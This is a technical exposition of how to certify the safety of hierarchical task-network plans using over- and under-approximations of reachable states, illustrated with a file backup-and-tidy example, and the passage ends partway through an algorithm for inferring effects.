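# Verifying the Safety of Hierarchical Plans with Bounds on Reachable States

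## Hierarchical plans, reachable states and safety claims

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action in advance. Given a description of the present situation, the available actions and a task, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that accomplishes the task. A hierarchical planner does this at several levels of detail, first choosing a few large steps, such as "back up the file" or "get to the airport", and then deciding how to carry out each one. Planners work this way because some tasks take far too many actions to plan one by one. Wolfe observes in *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* that earning a Ph.D. may take millions of actions at the level of reading a word or striking a key.

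A safety check on such a plan has to come early, while the details are still open. The checker must establish whether carrying out the plan could lead to a forbidden situation, such as a deleted file with no copy. Each large step stands for many courses of action, and the checker usually has no information about which one the agent will take. The checker can bound the set of situations the plan could lead to, from outside and from inside, instead of going through the courses of action one at a time.

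### States, actions and refinements

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, as complete as the model allows. In the simplest models, it is the set of facts that are true, and any fact missing from the set is false. Such a model with n possible facts has 2ⁿ possible states.

A *primitive action* is a step that the agent executes directly, such as one tool call or one robot motion. Its description consists of three lists: the facts it requires, the facts it deletes and the facts it adds. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, give the standard rule. An action a can run in state s if s contains everything in prec(a), and running it produces the state

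s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Every fact in s that is not on the delete list stays true in s′, and no fact becomes true unless it is on the add list. This is the *frame assumption*, which says that an action changes only the facts its description mentions. Any proof that uses the rule depends on this assumption, so its conclusion may not hold if a real tool changes something its description leaves out.

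A *high-level action* is a named task that the agent must carry out through a sequence of more basic actions, and a *refinement* is one permitted sequence. Lascarides, in *Planning and Acting in the Real World II*, uses the example of a trip from home to San Francisco airport. One refinement is to drive to the long-term car park and take the shuttle, which requires a car at home. Another is to take a taxi, which requires cash. The steps of a refinement may themselves be high-level actions, which the agent must refine until only primitive actions remain. Refinements can also be recursive. In Lascarides's grid-navigation example, the agent does nothing if it has arrived, and otherwise moves one square and navigates again.

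Much of the theory is written in terms of hierarchical task networks (HTNs), where a high-level action is usually called a "compound task" and a refinement a "method". In *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) deliberately avoid the phrase "high-level action" because an ordinary action always has the same effect, whereas the effect of a compound task depends on the methods chosen and on how its steps interleave with those of other tasks.

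So a high-level action leads to a set of possible results. Its *reachable set*, REACH(s, h), contains the states in which some complete refinement of h can end when the agent starts in s. For two actions in a row, the checker takes every state the first can end in and collects everything the second can reach from there:

REACH(s, [h₁, h₂]) = the union of REACH(s′, h₂) over all s′ in REACH(s, h₁).

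The model rarely contains these sets explicitly, so someone usually has to derive them. Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021) note in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* that compound tasks change the state through the primitive tasks they eventually introduce, but this change need not appear explicitly in the model.

Finally, the *unsafe set* contains the states that the plan must never enter. The reachable set covers only end states, so it may not include an unsafe state that a run enters and leaves before the end.

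### A backup and a tidy-up

A model with two facts is enough to show most of what can happen. O means the original file exists and B means a verified copy exists, which gives four states. The agent starts in {O}, with an original and no copy. The only unsafe state is the empty one, { }, in which neither exists and the user has lost the file.

The two high-level actions are Backup and Tidy. Backup has two refinements, copying to a disk and copying to the cloud. Each is a single primitive action that requires O, adds B and deletes nothing. Tidy's two refinements are a primitive action that deletes O and has no precondition, and the empty sequence, which leaves the original where it is.

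In the plan [Backup, Tidy], both ways of backing up end in {O, B}, because O carries over under the frame assumption. From {O, B}, Tidy ends in {B} if it deletes the original and in {O, B} if it does not. The plan therefore has four complete refinements but only two end states, and neither is unsafe. Without the backup, Tidy starts in {O} and can end in {O} or in { }.

### What "safe" can mean

Calling a plan safe is ambiguous. In the strongest sense, it means that *every refinement is safe*, so the agent never enters the unsafe set however it carries out the plan. [Backup, Tidy] is safe in this sense, but Tidy alone is not, because one of its refinements deletes the only copy.

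A weaker reading is that *some refinement is safe*, meaning that the agent has at least one safe way to carry out the plan. Tidy alone satisfies this because the agent can keep the original file. Another claim, about a single run, is that *the refinement actually executed is safe*. For Tidy alone, this is true only when the agent keeps the original.

Planning theory mostly holds, as Lascarides puts it, that a high-level plan achieves a goal if at least one of its implementations does, because the agent decides which one to execute. Computer scientists call this kind of favorable choice angelic. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* describes a choice operator that picks whatever value keeps the program from failing, and contrasts it with "demonic" input, which may take whatever value makes the program fail. Assuming angelic choice is reasonable for reaching goals, since a planner that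 has found a good refinement can execute it. It is much less reasonable for safety, because the program that picks the refinement may have no access to the unsafe set, or circumstances may pick it, as when a full disk forces the agent to use the cloud.

If every refinement is safe, then the executed one is safe too, provided the model covers that run. Knowing only that some refinement is safe does not guarantee this, unless another mechanism forces the agent to take the safe route. Even a proof that every refinement is safe does not show that the plan will accomplish anything. For example, Backup cannot run from {B}, because both of its refinements require O. Its reachable set is empty, so the claim that every refinement is safe is trivially true.

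Checking the claim about the executed refinement takes little computation once the agent has committed to a full list of primitive steps. The checker applies the update rule step by step and compares each state with the unsafe set. But many agents choose each refinement only when they come to it. For these agents, only a proof about every refinement can show, before the run begins, that the run will be safe.

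### Why listing the refinements fails

The obvious way to prove something about every refinement is to list them all. The backup plan has only four. A plan of six high-level actions, each with ten refinements into primitive steps, has a million, and a seventh such action makes it ten million. In *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell point to this growth as the drawback of their earlier planner, and they stress that the number of plans grows exponentially even when the state space is small. In one of their tests, which required an optimal plan for a simulated robot to move three objects, the earlier planner evaluated its action models a median of 40,752 times, while a planner that split the problem into subproblems and reused the solutions needed 1,505 evaluations. They were looking for optimal plans, but a safety checker that lists refinements faces the same exponential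 growth.

Nesting makes the number of possible refinements grow much faster. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) describes a hierarchy in which each task decomposes into two copies of the task one level down, so k levels yield 2ᵏ copies of the bottom task. Ten levels give 1,024 copies. If the bottom task has two refinements and the agent chooses separately for each copy, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ complete refinements, a number with 309 digits. With recursion, there may be infinitely many.

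But all these plans run over the same states. Suppose the six-action plan used only the facts O and B, and the checker already had the reachable set of each action from each state. It would need at most 6 × 4 = 24 look-ups to cover the million plans. The saving shrinks as the model grows, though. Forty facts give about a trillion states, which is also too many for a checker to handle individually.

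### Limits on exact checking

No algorithm always gives the exact answer for hierarchical task networks in general. *Plan existence* is the question of whether an initial task has any complete refinement that the agent can execute from the start. Erol and colleagues proved that this problem is only semi-decidable. A search that tries ever longer decompositions will find a plan if there is one, but no algorithm can always recognise that there is none.

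Their proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for rewriting symbols until only letters remain. Hierarchical plans have the same structure, with primitive actions in place of letters and refinements in place of rules. No algorithm can tell, for every pair of grammars, whether both can generate the same string. Erol and colleagues turn each grammar into a high-level action and leave the two unordered, so their steps can interleave. Each letter in the first grammar becomes a primitive action that makes a fact for that letter true. The same letter in the second becomes one that requires that fact and makes it false. Another fact, called "turn", makes the two grammars' actions alternate. An executable plan then exists exactly when both grammars can generate the same string.

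With a two-letter alphabet, this construction needs three facts and therefore only eight states. In ordinary planning, a finite state space guarantees an answer because a plan that visits a state twice has a shorter equivalent. This shortening may not be possible in hierarchical planning, because a high-level action can require the agent to pass through the same state many times.

Checking safety exactly is also undecidable. Suppose we add a final action to any such planning problem, ordered after all the others, and this action makes an unsafe fact true. The unsafe state is then reachable exactly when the original problem has a plan, so an exact safety checker would decide plan existence, which is impossible. Brand and colleagues use the same construction to show that deciding whether a given state is reachable is at least as hard as deciding plan existence. A systematic search through a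 plan's refinements will eventually find an unsafe one if it exists, but may run forever if the plan is safe. No other procedure can confirm safety in every safe case, because running it alongside the search would make safety decidable.

Restricting the hierarchy can restore decidability. One way is to forbid recursion, which Erol and colleagues do by giving each task a level and letting it decompose only into tasks of lower levels, as when a factory builds components before assembling them. Another is to put all steps in a fixed order, so that the steps of different tasks never mix. An algorithm can then fill in a table recording, for each task and each pair of states, whether the task can lead from the first state to the second. This table in effect lists the whole reachable set, and its size is exponential in the number of facts.

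Alford and colleagues worked out the exact cost of the combinations. For models without variables it is as follows.

| Recursion in the refinements | All steps in a fixed order | Steps may interleave |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Only through the last step | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Anywhere | EXPTIME | semi-decidable |

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the input size. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE allow exponential time and exponential memory, respectively. NEXPTIME allows exponential time for an algorithm that can make guesses and succeeds if any sequence of guesses works. In each decidable case, plan existence is among the hardest problems in its class.

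*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* restores decidability in another way, by letting the planner insert extra tasks anywhere in the plan. This freedom may be useful for planning, but a safety checker that allowed it would check a more permissive plan than the one it received.

A plan that is a plain sequence of high-level actions, like [Backup, Tidy], falls in the fixed-order column as long as its refinements are sequences too. Exact checking is possible there, but the computation it needs can become unmanageable in the worst case. Concurrency is a more serious problem. If Backup and Tidy run side by side, the agent can delete the original before it has made a copy. Brand and colleagues show that even without high-level actions, plan existence is NP-complete for several independent chains of steps, with at most five distinct actions and four reachable states.

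### What a certificate requires

Since exact answers are expensive or impossible, a practical checker needs permission to give up, and its possible verdicts are "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown". Such a checker is *sound* for safety if, whenever it answers "safe", every execution covered by the model avoids the unsafe set. It is *complete* if it answers "safe" for every plan of which that is true. The two properties are independent. A checker that always answers "unknown" is sound and useless, while one that always answers "safe" is complete and dangerous. (Planning researchers apply the same words to planners: a sound planner returns only plans that work, and a complete one finds a plan whenever there is one.)

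A safety *certificate* is a proof that every execution covered by the model avoids the unsafe set, so the checker that produces it must be sound. Completeness is desirable but not required. No sound checker can be complete for unrestricted hierarchies, and in other cases it may be worth giving up completeness for speed. For example, Olz and colleagues describe a relaxed version of the problem for fixed-order hierarchies that allows a program to infer preconditions and effects of compound tasks in polynomial time.

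An incomplete checker sometimes refuses to certify a safe plan. Suppose its description of Backup is only that it may add B. The checker must then allow for a run of [Backup, Tidy] in which no copy exists and Tidy deletes the original, so it doesn't certify the plan, even though the plan is in fact safe. Somebody then has to look more closely at how Backup works, but this is less serious than wrongly certifying an unsafe plan, which could result in losing the file.

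## What over- and under-approximations prove about a plan

A checker that cannot compute a plan's reachable set exactly may still be able to compute a larger set and a smaller one. An *over-approximation*, written REACH+(s, h), contains every state that h can end in from s, and perhaps others. An *under-approximation*, written REACH−(s, h), contains only such states, and perhaps omits some. So for every state s and every action or plan h,

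REACH−(s, h) ⊆ REACH(s, h) ⊆ REACH+(s, h).

A bound can be correct but useless. For any action, the set of all states is a correct REACH+ and the empty set is a correct REACH−. The closer the two sets are to each other, the more questions about a plan we can answer with them.

These bounds come from the *angelic semantics* of high-level actions, which Srivastava, Russell and Pinto credit to Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007) in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*. This semantics defines the meaning of a high-level action as its reachable set. It treats the choice of refinement as angelic, so a plan counts as successful if at least one state in its reachable set is a goal state. Wolfe describes the aim as identifying whether a high-level plan works without first considering its low-level implementations.

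### Two results about goals

Two sets *meet* if they share at least one state, and one *misses* the other if they share none. Let G be the set of states in which the goal holds. Lascarides gives the two results that angelic planning relies on:

- If REACH+(s, p) misses G, no refinement of the plan p achieves the goal from s. The planner can discard p along with all its refinements.
- If REACH−(s, p) meets G, at least one refinement of p achieves the goal from s. The planner can commit to p before working out the details.

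If REACH+(s, p) contains no state in the goal set G, then no refinement of p achieves the goal from s, because every state in which a refinement can end is in REACH(s, p) and therefore in REACH+(s, p). If REACH−(s, p) contains a state in G, then at least one refinement achieves the goal, because some refinement ends in each state in REACH−(s, p).

If REACH+ intersects G and REACH− does not, the bounds don't settle whether the plan can reach G. This can happen with the trip to San Francisco airport. The agent starts with cash and a car at home. Taking a taxi uses up the cash and leaves the car at home, while driving moves the car to the airport car park and leaves the cash untouched. A description that lists these possible changes separately also allows both on the same trip, which no refinement brings about. Suppose G is the set of states in which the car is in the car park and the agent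 has no cash to pay for parking. REACH+ contains such a state and a correct REACH− cannot, so the planner can't tell from the bounds that G is unreachable.

The planner then has to replace a high-level action with its refinements and check again. The check always gives an answer for a plan of only primitive actions, because the update rule gives the exact end state and the two bounds can coincide.

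A planner that commits to a plan based on REACH− must still find a combination of refinements that succeeds, and there may be only one. Stronger assumptions about the high-level model can remove this search. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) uses the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions, and assumes that the high-level model is a "sound abstraction" of the low-level one. Under this assumption, if a sequence of high-level actions achieves a condition, the planner can refine the actions one at a time, independently and without backtracking, and the resulting plan is certain to achieve the condition. This typically makes the search space exponentially smaller in the length of the high-level plan.

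Tidy does not fit this scheme if the high-level model includes O, the proposition that the original exists. One refinement of Tidy makes O false and the other leaves it true, so no single definite effect describes both. Reachable sets can describe actions like Tidy, but their guarantee about goals is only that some refinement achieves the goal.

### The same results for unsafe states

The two proofs work for any set of states, desirable or not, so we can replace G with the unsafe set U to get the verdicts of a safety checker.

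| Result of the check on a set X | If X is the goal | If X is the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| REACH+ misses X | No refinement achieves the goal | No refinement ends unsafely: "safe" |
| REACH− meets X | Some refinement achieves the goal | Some refinement ends unsafely: "unsafe" |
| REACH+ meets X, REACH− misses X | Undecided | Undecided: "unknown" |

The remaining combination, in which REACH− intersects X but REACH+ does not, is impossible because REACH− is a subset of REACH+. If a program reports this combination, at least one of its bounds is wrong.

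"Unsafe" here means that at least one refinement is unsafe, though the agent may still carry out the plan without harm. "Safe" covers only the states where refinements end, and a full certificate must also cover the intermediate states.

The over- and under-approximations switch roles when the question is whether a plan is safe rather than whether it reaches the goal. Wolfe and colleagues call the over-approximation an "optimistic" description and the under-approximation a "pessimistic" one. They consider pessimistic descriptions potentially much more interesting because these let a planner commit to provably correct abstract plans. A safety checker instead uses the optimistic description to approve a plan and the pessimistic one to reject it. The names are therefore misleading for safety, where overestimating what the agent can reach is the cautious choice.

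Mistakes in the bounds also affect planners and safety checkers differently. If REACH+ leaves out a reachable state, a planner may discard a plan that would have worked, but it will probably find another. A safety checker may certify a plan that loses the file. An error in REACH− is worse for the planner, which may commit to a plan that has no working refinement, while the checker only rejects a safe plan. If REACH+ is correct but too large, the checker answers "unknown" more often than necessary but never wrongly answers "safe".

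*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) extends the idea to costs, with the verdicts above as limiting cases. Vega-Brown and Roy compute lower and upper bounds on the cost of getting from a set of states S to another set S′ by a given high-level action. An infinite lower bound means that no way of carrying out the action leads from any state in S to any state in S′. A finite upper bound means that from each state in S there is some way to reach S′. They used such bounds to find near-optimal motion plans for robots in problems with 10¹³ states.

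If S′ is the unsafe set, an infinite lower bound proves that the plan cannot end in an unsafe state from any starting state in S, which helps when the checker does not know exactly where the agent will start. A finite lower bound, however large, does not prove the plan safe, because the agent might still end in an unsafe state. A finite upper bound proves the plan unsafe from every starting state in S, which is more than a checker needs to reject the plan, since one bad starting state would be enough.

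### The certificate for [Backup, Tidy]

In the backup example, the agent starts in {O} and the only unsafe state is { }. Suppose the checker has only two rough descriptions:

- If Backup starts with an original, it ends with B true. Whether O is still true afterwards is left open.
- Tidy never changes B. It may leave O either true or false.

The description of Backup gives

REACH+({O}, Backup) = {{B}, {O, B}}.

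This is larger than the true reachable set, which contains only {O, B}. The checker now applies the description of Tidy to both of these states, since Tidy might start in either. B is true in both and Tidy does not change it, so

REACH+({O}, [Backup, Tidy]) = {{B}, {O, B}}.

This set does not contain { }, so no refinement of the plan ends with the file lost.

To complete the certificate, the checker must cover the rest of the run. In this example, every refinement is either a single primitive action or the empty sequence, so the agent visits only the starting state, the state after Backup and the state after Tidy. The starting state is safe, and the sets computed for the other two contain no unsafe states. Every execution the model covers therefore avoids the unsafe states.

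The checker's proof depends on only two facts, that a completed Backup leaves a copy and that Tidy never removes one, so the checker does not have to list any of the four refinements. If somebody later adds a third way of backing up, such as copying to a memory stick, or any number of others, the certificate still holds as long as each new refinement fits the description of Backup and is a single step.

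Under the weaker description of Backup, in which it only *may* make B true, REACH+({O}, Backup) is {{O}, {O, B}}, and REACH+ for the whole plan contains all four states, including { }. The checker can no longer answer "safe", but it cannot answer "unsafe" either, because that would require { } to be in REACH−. A correct REACH− cannot contain { }, since no refinement of [Backup, Tidy] ends there. In general, correct bounds never lead a checker to call a safe plan unsafe.

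Tidy alone, starting in {O}, does get the verdict "unsafe". An under-approximation doesn't have to cover all refinements, so the checker can ignore the one that keeps the original and use only the one that deletes it. This gives REACH−({O}, Tidy) = {{ }}, which intersects the unsafe set, so that one refinement is enough for the verdict.

### When a safe ending exists but the agent need not choose it

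A single test for both safety and success can show that some refinement achieves the goal and ends in a safe state, but not that the plan is safe. The test checks whether REACH−(s, p) intersects G \ U, the set of goal states that are not unsafe.

Suppose the user wants to free disk space, so the goal is that O is false. A new high-level action, FreeSpace, has two refinements. From {O}, the first copies the file to the cloud and then deletes the original, ending in {B}. The second just deletes the original, ending in { }. Both achieve the goal, but the safe part of the goal is only {{B}}. An under-approximation based on the first refinement alone gives REACH−({O}, FreeSpace) = {{B}}. This set intersects the safe part of the goal, which proves that the agent can free the space without losing the file.

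The agent can also free the space by deleting the only copy, which takes one step instead of the careful method's two. An agent that prefers short plans will pick the deletion. The proof does not rule this out, because it establishes that a certain refinement exists but does not restrict which refinement the agent executes. The under-approximation above omits the unsafe set, so the risk can be seen only in REACH+, which must include { } and therefore leaves the plan's safety unresolved.

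There are two ways to turn the proof into a guarantee, and both prevent the agent from using the dangerous refinement. The planner can find the refinement that ends in {B} and give the agent exactly those steps, which the checker can then verify one by one. Or the designer can delete the dangerous refinement from the hierarchy, so that FreeSpace can end only in {B} and the check on REACH+ succeeds.

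A user who wants both safety and success needs two separate results. If REACH+ misses U and REACH− meets G, every refinement ends safely and at least one achieves the goal. A stronger result holds if REACH+ lies entirely inside G \ U and REACH− is not empty, because then every complete refinement achieves the goal safely and at least one exists. REACH− must not be empty because a plan that cannot run, such as Backup starting from {B}, has an empty reachable set and passes any test on REACH+. If the goal is to have a verified copy, [Backup, Tidy] meets this stronger standard, since B is true in both states of its REACH+ and at least one refinement can run.

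### Who makes each choice

The two kinds of verdict make different assumptions about who chooses the refinement. *Angelic Processes* (Ribeiro, 2014) explains that angelic choice first appeared in the theory of automata and Turing machines, where a program can implement it by backtracking, which means undoing a choice that leads to failure and trying another. A planner can do the same while it is still planning, but an agent that has already deleted a file may be unable to restore it.

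Srivastava and colleagues show that a solvable problem can become unsolvable when a model treats the agent's own choice as demonic, so that the agent must plan for every outcome. In their example, a robot can place a block from the left or from the right, and its gripper ends up on the side from which it approached. Suppose the model leaves out the direction of approach and records only that the gripper may end up on either side. If the environment chooses the side, no plan can guarantee that the block is in place with the gripper on the left, even though the robot can easily achieve this by approaching from the left.

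In a safety check, the more dangerous error is the opposite one, where the checker assumes that the agent will choose refinements well but something else makes the choice. The test on REACH+ avoids this error because, if REACH+ does not intersect the unsafe set, the plan is safe whoever chooses, even an adversary who picks the worst refinement every time.

Because of this caution, the checker rejects Tidy alone even if the agent always keeps an original that has no copy. If the designers can show that the agent follows this rule, they can add it to the model by making B a precondition of the deletion. The only refinement of Tidy that remains from {O} is then the empty one, so the checker can certify Tidy. But the certificate now depends on the rule, so whatever carries out the deletion must enforce it.

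### When primitive actions have uncertain outcomes

So far every primitive action has had exactly one result. Chen and Bercher (2021), in *Fully Observable Nondeterministic HTN Planning*, drop this assumption. In their model, a primitive action a has k alternative effects, each with its own add list and delete list, and running it in state s can produce any state in the set

γ(a, s) = {(s \ delᵢ(a)) ∪ addᵢ(a) : i = 1, …, k}.

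The agent chooses the action but not which of its effects occurs. When the model includes such actions, REACH(s, p) contains every state in which some refinement can end under some combination of outcomes.

The safety test still works. If REACH+ contains all of these states and no unsafe ones, no refinement can end in an unsafe state, whatever the outcomes. If the cloud service sometimes moves the file instead of copying it, for example, Backup can end in {B} as well as {O, B}. The certificate for [Backup, Tidy] needs no change, because the rough description of Backup already allowed both states.

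Suppose instead that a copy can fail and leave the agent in {O}. The old description of Backup is now false, and a corrected REACH+ for the plan contains { }, because the agent could delete the original after a failed backup. The rule for reading the verdict is the same as before, but with this larger set the checker has to withdraw the certificate. An "unsafe" verdict also still refutes the claim that every execution is safe, since a state in both REACH− and U shows that at least one refinement can end badly under at least one combination of outcomes.

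The simple reading of REACH− for goals no longer holds. If copying to the disk and copying to the cloud can each either succeed or fail, Backup can end in {O, B}, so this state may belong to REACH−. Neither refinement of Backup guarantees a copy, but the simple reading would treat the state's membership in REACH− as proof that one of them does. Chen and Bercher call a plan a weak solution if the agent can complete it only with favorable outcomes, and a strong solution if the agent can complete it whatever happens. To check whether a fixed sequence of steps is a strong solution, they collect all the states that could hold before each step and require that the step can run in every one of them.

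A planner needs to establish that *some refinement achieves the goal for all outcomes*. The reachable set alone is not enough to decide this. Starting from {O}, the unreliable Backup just described has the reachable set {{O}, {O, B}}. So does a version in which copying to the disk always works and copying to the cloud always fails. The agent can guarantee a copy in this second version by choosing the disk, but it cannot guarantee one in the first.

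One remedy is to check each refinement separately. For a refinement r, let OUT(s, r) be the set of states in which r can end from s under all possible outcomes. If r can always run to completion and OUT(s, r) lies inside G, then r is guaranteed to achieve the goal. To guarantee that it does so safely, OUT(s, r) has to lie inside G \ U. The checker can still use approximations, but it needs both kinds at once. It may leave out refinements, because it needs only one that works, but it must include every possible outcome of each refinement it considers, because a single overlooked failure would invalidate the guarantee. Srivastava and colleagues use the same nesting in their action descriptions, where the outer choice is an angelic one among the agent's options and the inner choice is an ordinary nondeterministic one among the possible effects of each option.

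Whether a strong solution exists can also depend on when the agent chooses a refinement. In *Flexible FOND HTN Planning* (Chen and Bercher, 2022), where FOND stands for "fully observable nondeterministic", the agent can see how one action turns out before it refines the next. In the paper's example, a primitive action leads to one of two states and is followed by a high-level action with two refinements, each of which can run in only one of those states. If the agent has to choose the refinement beforehand, it may pick the wrong one, so no strong solution exists, but if it waits, it can always pick the right one. The same would be true in the backup example if the opening step could leave either the disk or the cloud available, but not both.

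A planner can search for such a strategy by looking for one refinement that works for each high-level action and checking that every possible outcome of each primitive action can lead to success. Waiting makes the problem harder. For hierarchies with a fixed order and no recursion, deciding whether a strong solution exists is PSPACE-complete if the agent fixes its refinements in advance and EXPTIME-complete if it can wait. Fixing them in advance makes the problem no harder than it is without uncertainty. Chen and Bercher also define a "strong cyclic" solution, which is guaranteed to finish eventually but may take arbitrarily long. An example would be an agent that retries a failed copy until it succeeds, provided the copy does not fail forever.

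A planner may be able to do this reasoning at the high level alone. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) gives conditions under which a high-level plan that works for all outcomes has a matching low-level strategy. In its example, an agent must reach a particular location using a high-level action called driveAndTryFix, and the high-level strategy that gets it there has a low-level refinement.

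When the model does not allow such shortcuts, the problem resembles a two-player game. Dekker and Behnke prove that one class of hierarchical problems, with uncertain outcomes and refinements fixed in advance, is equivalent to a game in which the players take turns applying actions. One player chooses the number of moves beforehand and wins if the goal is true after the last one. Deciding whether this player has a winning strategy for some number of moves is EXPSPACE-complete. A checker that only certifies safety does not have to solve this game, because REACH+ covers both players' moves, including those of an agent that waits for each outcome before choosing.

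## Obtaining sound bounds for a single high-level action

The certificate for [Backup, Tidy] relied on a short description of each action. An error in either description could have made the proof wrong, so they need justification. A designer can write the descriptions by hand and have a program test them against the refinements, or a program can derive them from the hierarchy. An agent can also estimate them by trying the actions, but the result is then no longer a proof.

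### A notation for definite and possible effects

The 2007 paper that introduced angelic semantics also defined a notation for such descriptions. It extends STRIPS, the usual three-list format for primitive actions, with lists of possible additions and possible deletions. If add and del are the definite effects, and padd and pdel the possible ones, the description stands for the set

{(s \ (del ∪ D)) ∪ add ∪ A : A ⊆ padd, D ⊆ pdel}.

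A and D range over all choices, so each possible effect may or may not occur, independently of the others. A fact on both lists of possible effects can end up true or false. If s lacks a required fact, the set is empty.

The actions in the backup example have these descriptions:

| Action | Requires | Effects | Valid as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | O | add B | REACH+ and REACH− |
| Backup (rough) | O | add B, possibly delete O | REACH+ only |
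| Tidy | nothing | possibly delete O | REACH+ and REACH− |
| Tidy (rough) | nothing | possibly add O, possibly delete O | REACH+ only |
| Tidy (deletion only) | nothing | delete O | REACH− only |

The rough description of Backup is not a valid REACH−, because it would mean that Backup can end in {B}, and neither refinement deletes the original. An over-approximation therefore stays sound if it includes a possible effect that never occurs, but an under-approximation does not.

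Some actions have effects that depend on the starting state, so their descriptions need conditions. For example, FreeSpace either copies the file to the cloud and deletes the original, or just deletes it. Its exact description is "if O is true, delete O and possibly add B; otherwise change nothing". Without the condition, the description would let FreeSpace turn { } into {B}, recovering a file that no longer exists. This would make REACH+ larger than necessary and REACH− incorrect.

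The notation cannot express a link between two possible effects. Suppose an action, Migrate, either copies the file to the cloud and then deletes the original, or does nothing. From {O} it can end in {B} or {O}. The smallest REACH+ that a single set of lists can express is "possibly add B, possibly delete O", which allows all four states, including the one where the file is lost, so a checker using it will raise a false alarm about Migrate. The designer can avoid this by writing two alternative descriptions and taking the union of their sets, but with enough alternatives the checker is in effect listing refinements again.

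### Testing a hand-written bound

A program can test a description by looking only one level down the hierarchy. For a refinement r of h, it computes REACH+(s, r) and REACH−(s, r) by applying the descriptions of the steps of r one after another. The tests are:

- REACH+(s, h) must contain REACH+(s, r) for every refinement r of h.
- REACH−(s, h) must lie within the union of REACH−(s, r) over all refinements r of h.

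Both must hold for every state s, and the descriptions of primitive actions must also be correct. The ten-level doubling hierarchy has 2¹⁰²⁴ complete refinements, but because the local test looks only one level down, it checks just twelve refinements, one for each of the ten upper tasks and two for the bottom task.

If the descriptions have no conditions, the program can also avoid going through the states one by one by testing REACH+ separately for each fact. An action can leave a fact alone, make it true or make it false. The last step in a sequence that sets the fact determines its final value, so the program can work backwards through the refinement, collecting what each step may do to the fact and stopping at the first step that cannot leave it alone. The description of h passes if, for every fact, it allows everything collected.

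Suppose a designer adds an action called Archive whose only refinement is [Backup, Tidy], and describes it as "requires O, adds B, possibly deletes O". B ends up true because Backup makes it true and Tidy doesn't change it. Tidy may make O false or leave it unchanged, and Backup's rough description allows the same two outcomes. Archive's description passes the check, so other plans can now use it without reference to the refinement.

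The test also catches changes to the hierarchy that make a description wrong. If somebody adds "schedule a copy for tonight" as a refinement of Backup, the test fails and identifies that refinement as the cause, because it does not change B, while Backup is described as making B true.

### Why recursion affects the two tests differently

If REACH+ passes the local test, it is correct, even if actions refer to themselves in their refinements. To prove this, let X be any function that assigns a set of states X(s, h) to each state s and action h, and define F(X) by looking one level down. For a high-level action h, F(X)(s, h) is the union of X(s, r) over the refinements r of h. For a primitive action, it is the set of states the action can actually produce from s. Enlarging X never removes states from F(X).

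Let R₀ assign the empty set to everything, and let Rₖ₊₁ = F(Rₖ). Then Rₖ contains exactly the end states of complete refinements nested at most k levels deep. Every complete refinement has finite depth, so REACH is the union of all the Rₖ. REACH is also the *least fixed point* of F, the smallest assignment that F leaves unchanged.

An assignment X passes the test for REACH+ if F(X) ⊆ X. The set R₀ is empty, so R₀ ⊆ X. And if Rₖ ⊆ X, then

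Rₖ₊₁ = F(Rₖ) ⊆ F(X) ⊆ X.

By induction, X contains every Rₖ and therefore contains REACH. The proof still works when primitive actions have uncertain outcomes, as long as F includes every possible outcome.

The test for REACH− reverses the inclusion to X ⊆ F(X), and the induction no longer works. For example, an action Loop whose only refinement is Loop itself has no complete refinement, so its reachable set is empty. But the test only checks whether REACH−(s, Loop) is a subset of itself, which is always true. It would therefore accept a designer's claim that Loop backs up the file or a claim that Loop destroys the file.

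The same thing can happen with a more realistic action, such as the recursive navigation action, which moves the agent one square and calls itself until the agent has arrived. Suppose the agent is in a walled-off room with several squares, and the action's description includes a destination outside the room as a possible end point. From each square in the room, the agent can move to a neighbouring square from which, according to the same description, navigation can reach the destination. The description therefore passes the local test at every square, even though no route exists.

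To rule this out, the designer must supply a termination argument. One way is to assign a number to each claim of the form "h can end in s′ from s" and require that some refinement supports the claim using only claims with smaller numbers. Each claim then reduces to primitive actions and empty refinements in finitely many steps. For navigation, the number can be the length of the shortest route, and no route exists from inside the walled-off room. Hierarchies without recursion don't need an extra argument, because each action's level already provides a suitable number.

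A program can also compute both bounds by applying F repeatedly. If it starts with the empty set everywhere, each Rₖ is a valid REACH−, so it can stop at any time. If it starts with the set of all states everywhere, each result is a valid REACH+, because REACH = F(REACH) and F preserves inclusion. The second computation may never get close to REACH, and for Loop it stays at the set of all states.

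Certifying safety requires only REACH+, so recursion adds no proof obligation. However, the safety test covers only end states. An action that deletes the only copy of a file and then calls itself forever has no complete refinement, so the empty set is a correct REACH+ for it, even though the agent loses the file at the first step.

### Inferring effects from the hierarchy

Writing a description for every high-level action by hand takes time, and designers make mistakes. For hierarchies whose steps have a fixed order, Olz and colleagues instead derive the descriptions from the refinements. They start from the set REACH(s, h). A fact is a guaranteed postcondition from s if it is true in every state in this set, and a possible postcondition if it is true in at least one. A postcondition must also be a change to count as an effect, since a fact may be true afterwards only because it was true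 before. The same definitions apply to facts that become false. The general versions cover every state from which the action can run.

Exact effects are hard to compute. To decide whether h can ever add a fact f, a program can start from the state in which every fact except f is true and check whether some refinement of h can run and make f true. This one starting state is enough because preconditions in the model used by Olz and colleagues only require facts to be true, so extra facts never block an action. But this check is a plan existence problem, and they prove that inferring effects is as hard as solving such problems. For fixed-order hierarchies, inferring effects is PSPACE-complete or EXPTIME-complete, depending on the recursion.

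They make the problem tractable by ignoring the preconditions of primitive actions. A program can then find the effects of h on a fact f in polynomial time, even with recursion:

1. Remove every primitive action that neither adds nor deletes f.
2. Mark each high-level action that now has an empty complete refinement. Start with those that have an empty refinement directly, then add those with a refinement made up entirely of marked actions, and repeat until nothing changes.
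3. In each refinement, find the last step that is primitive or unmarked, and remove everything before it.
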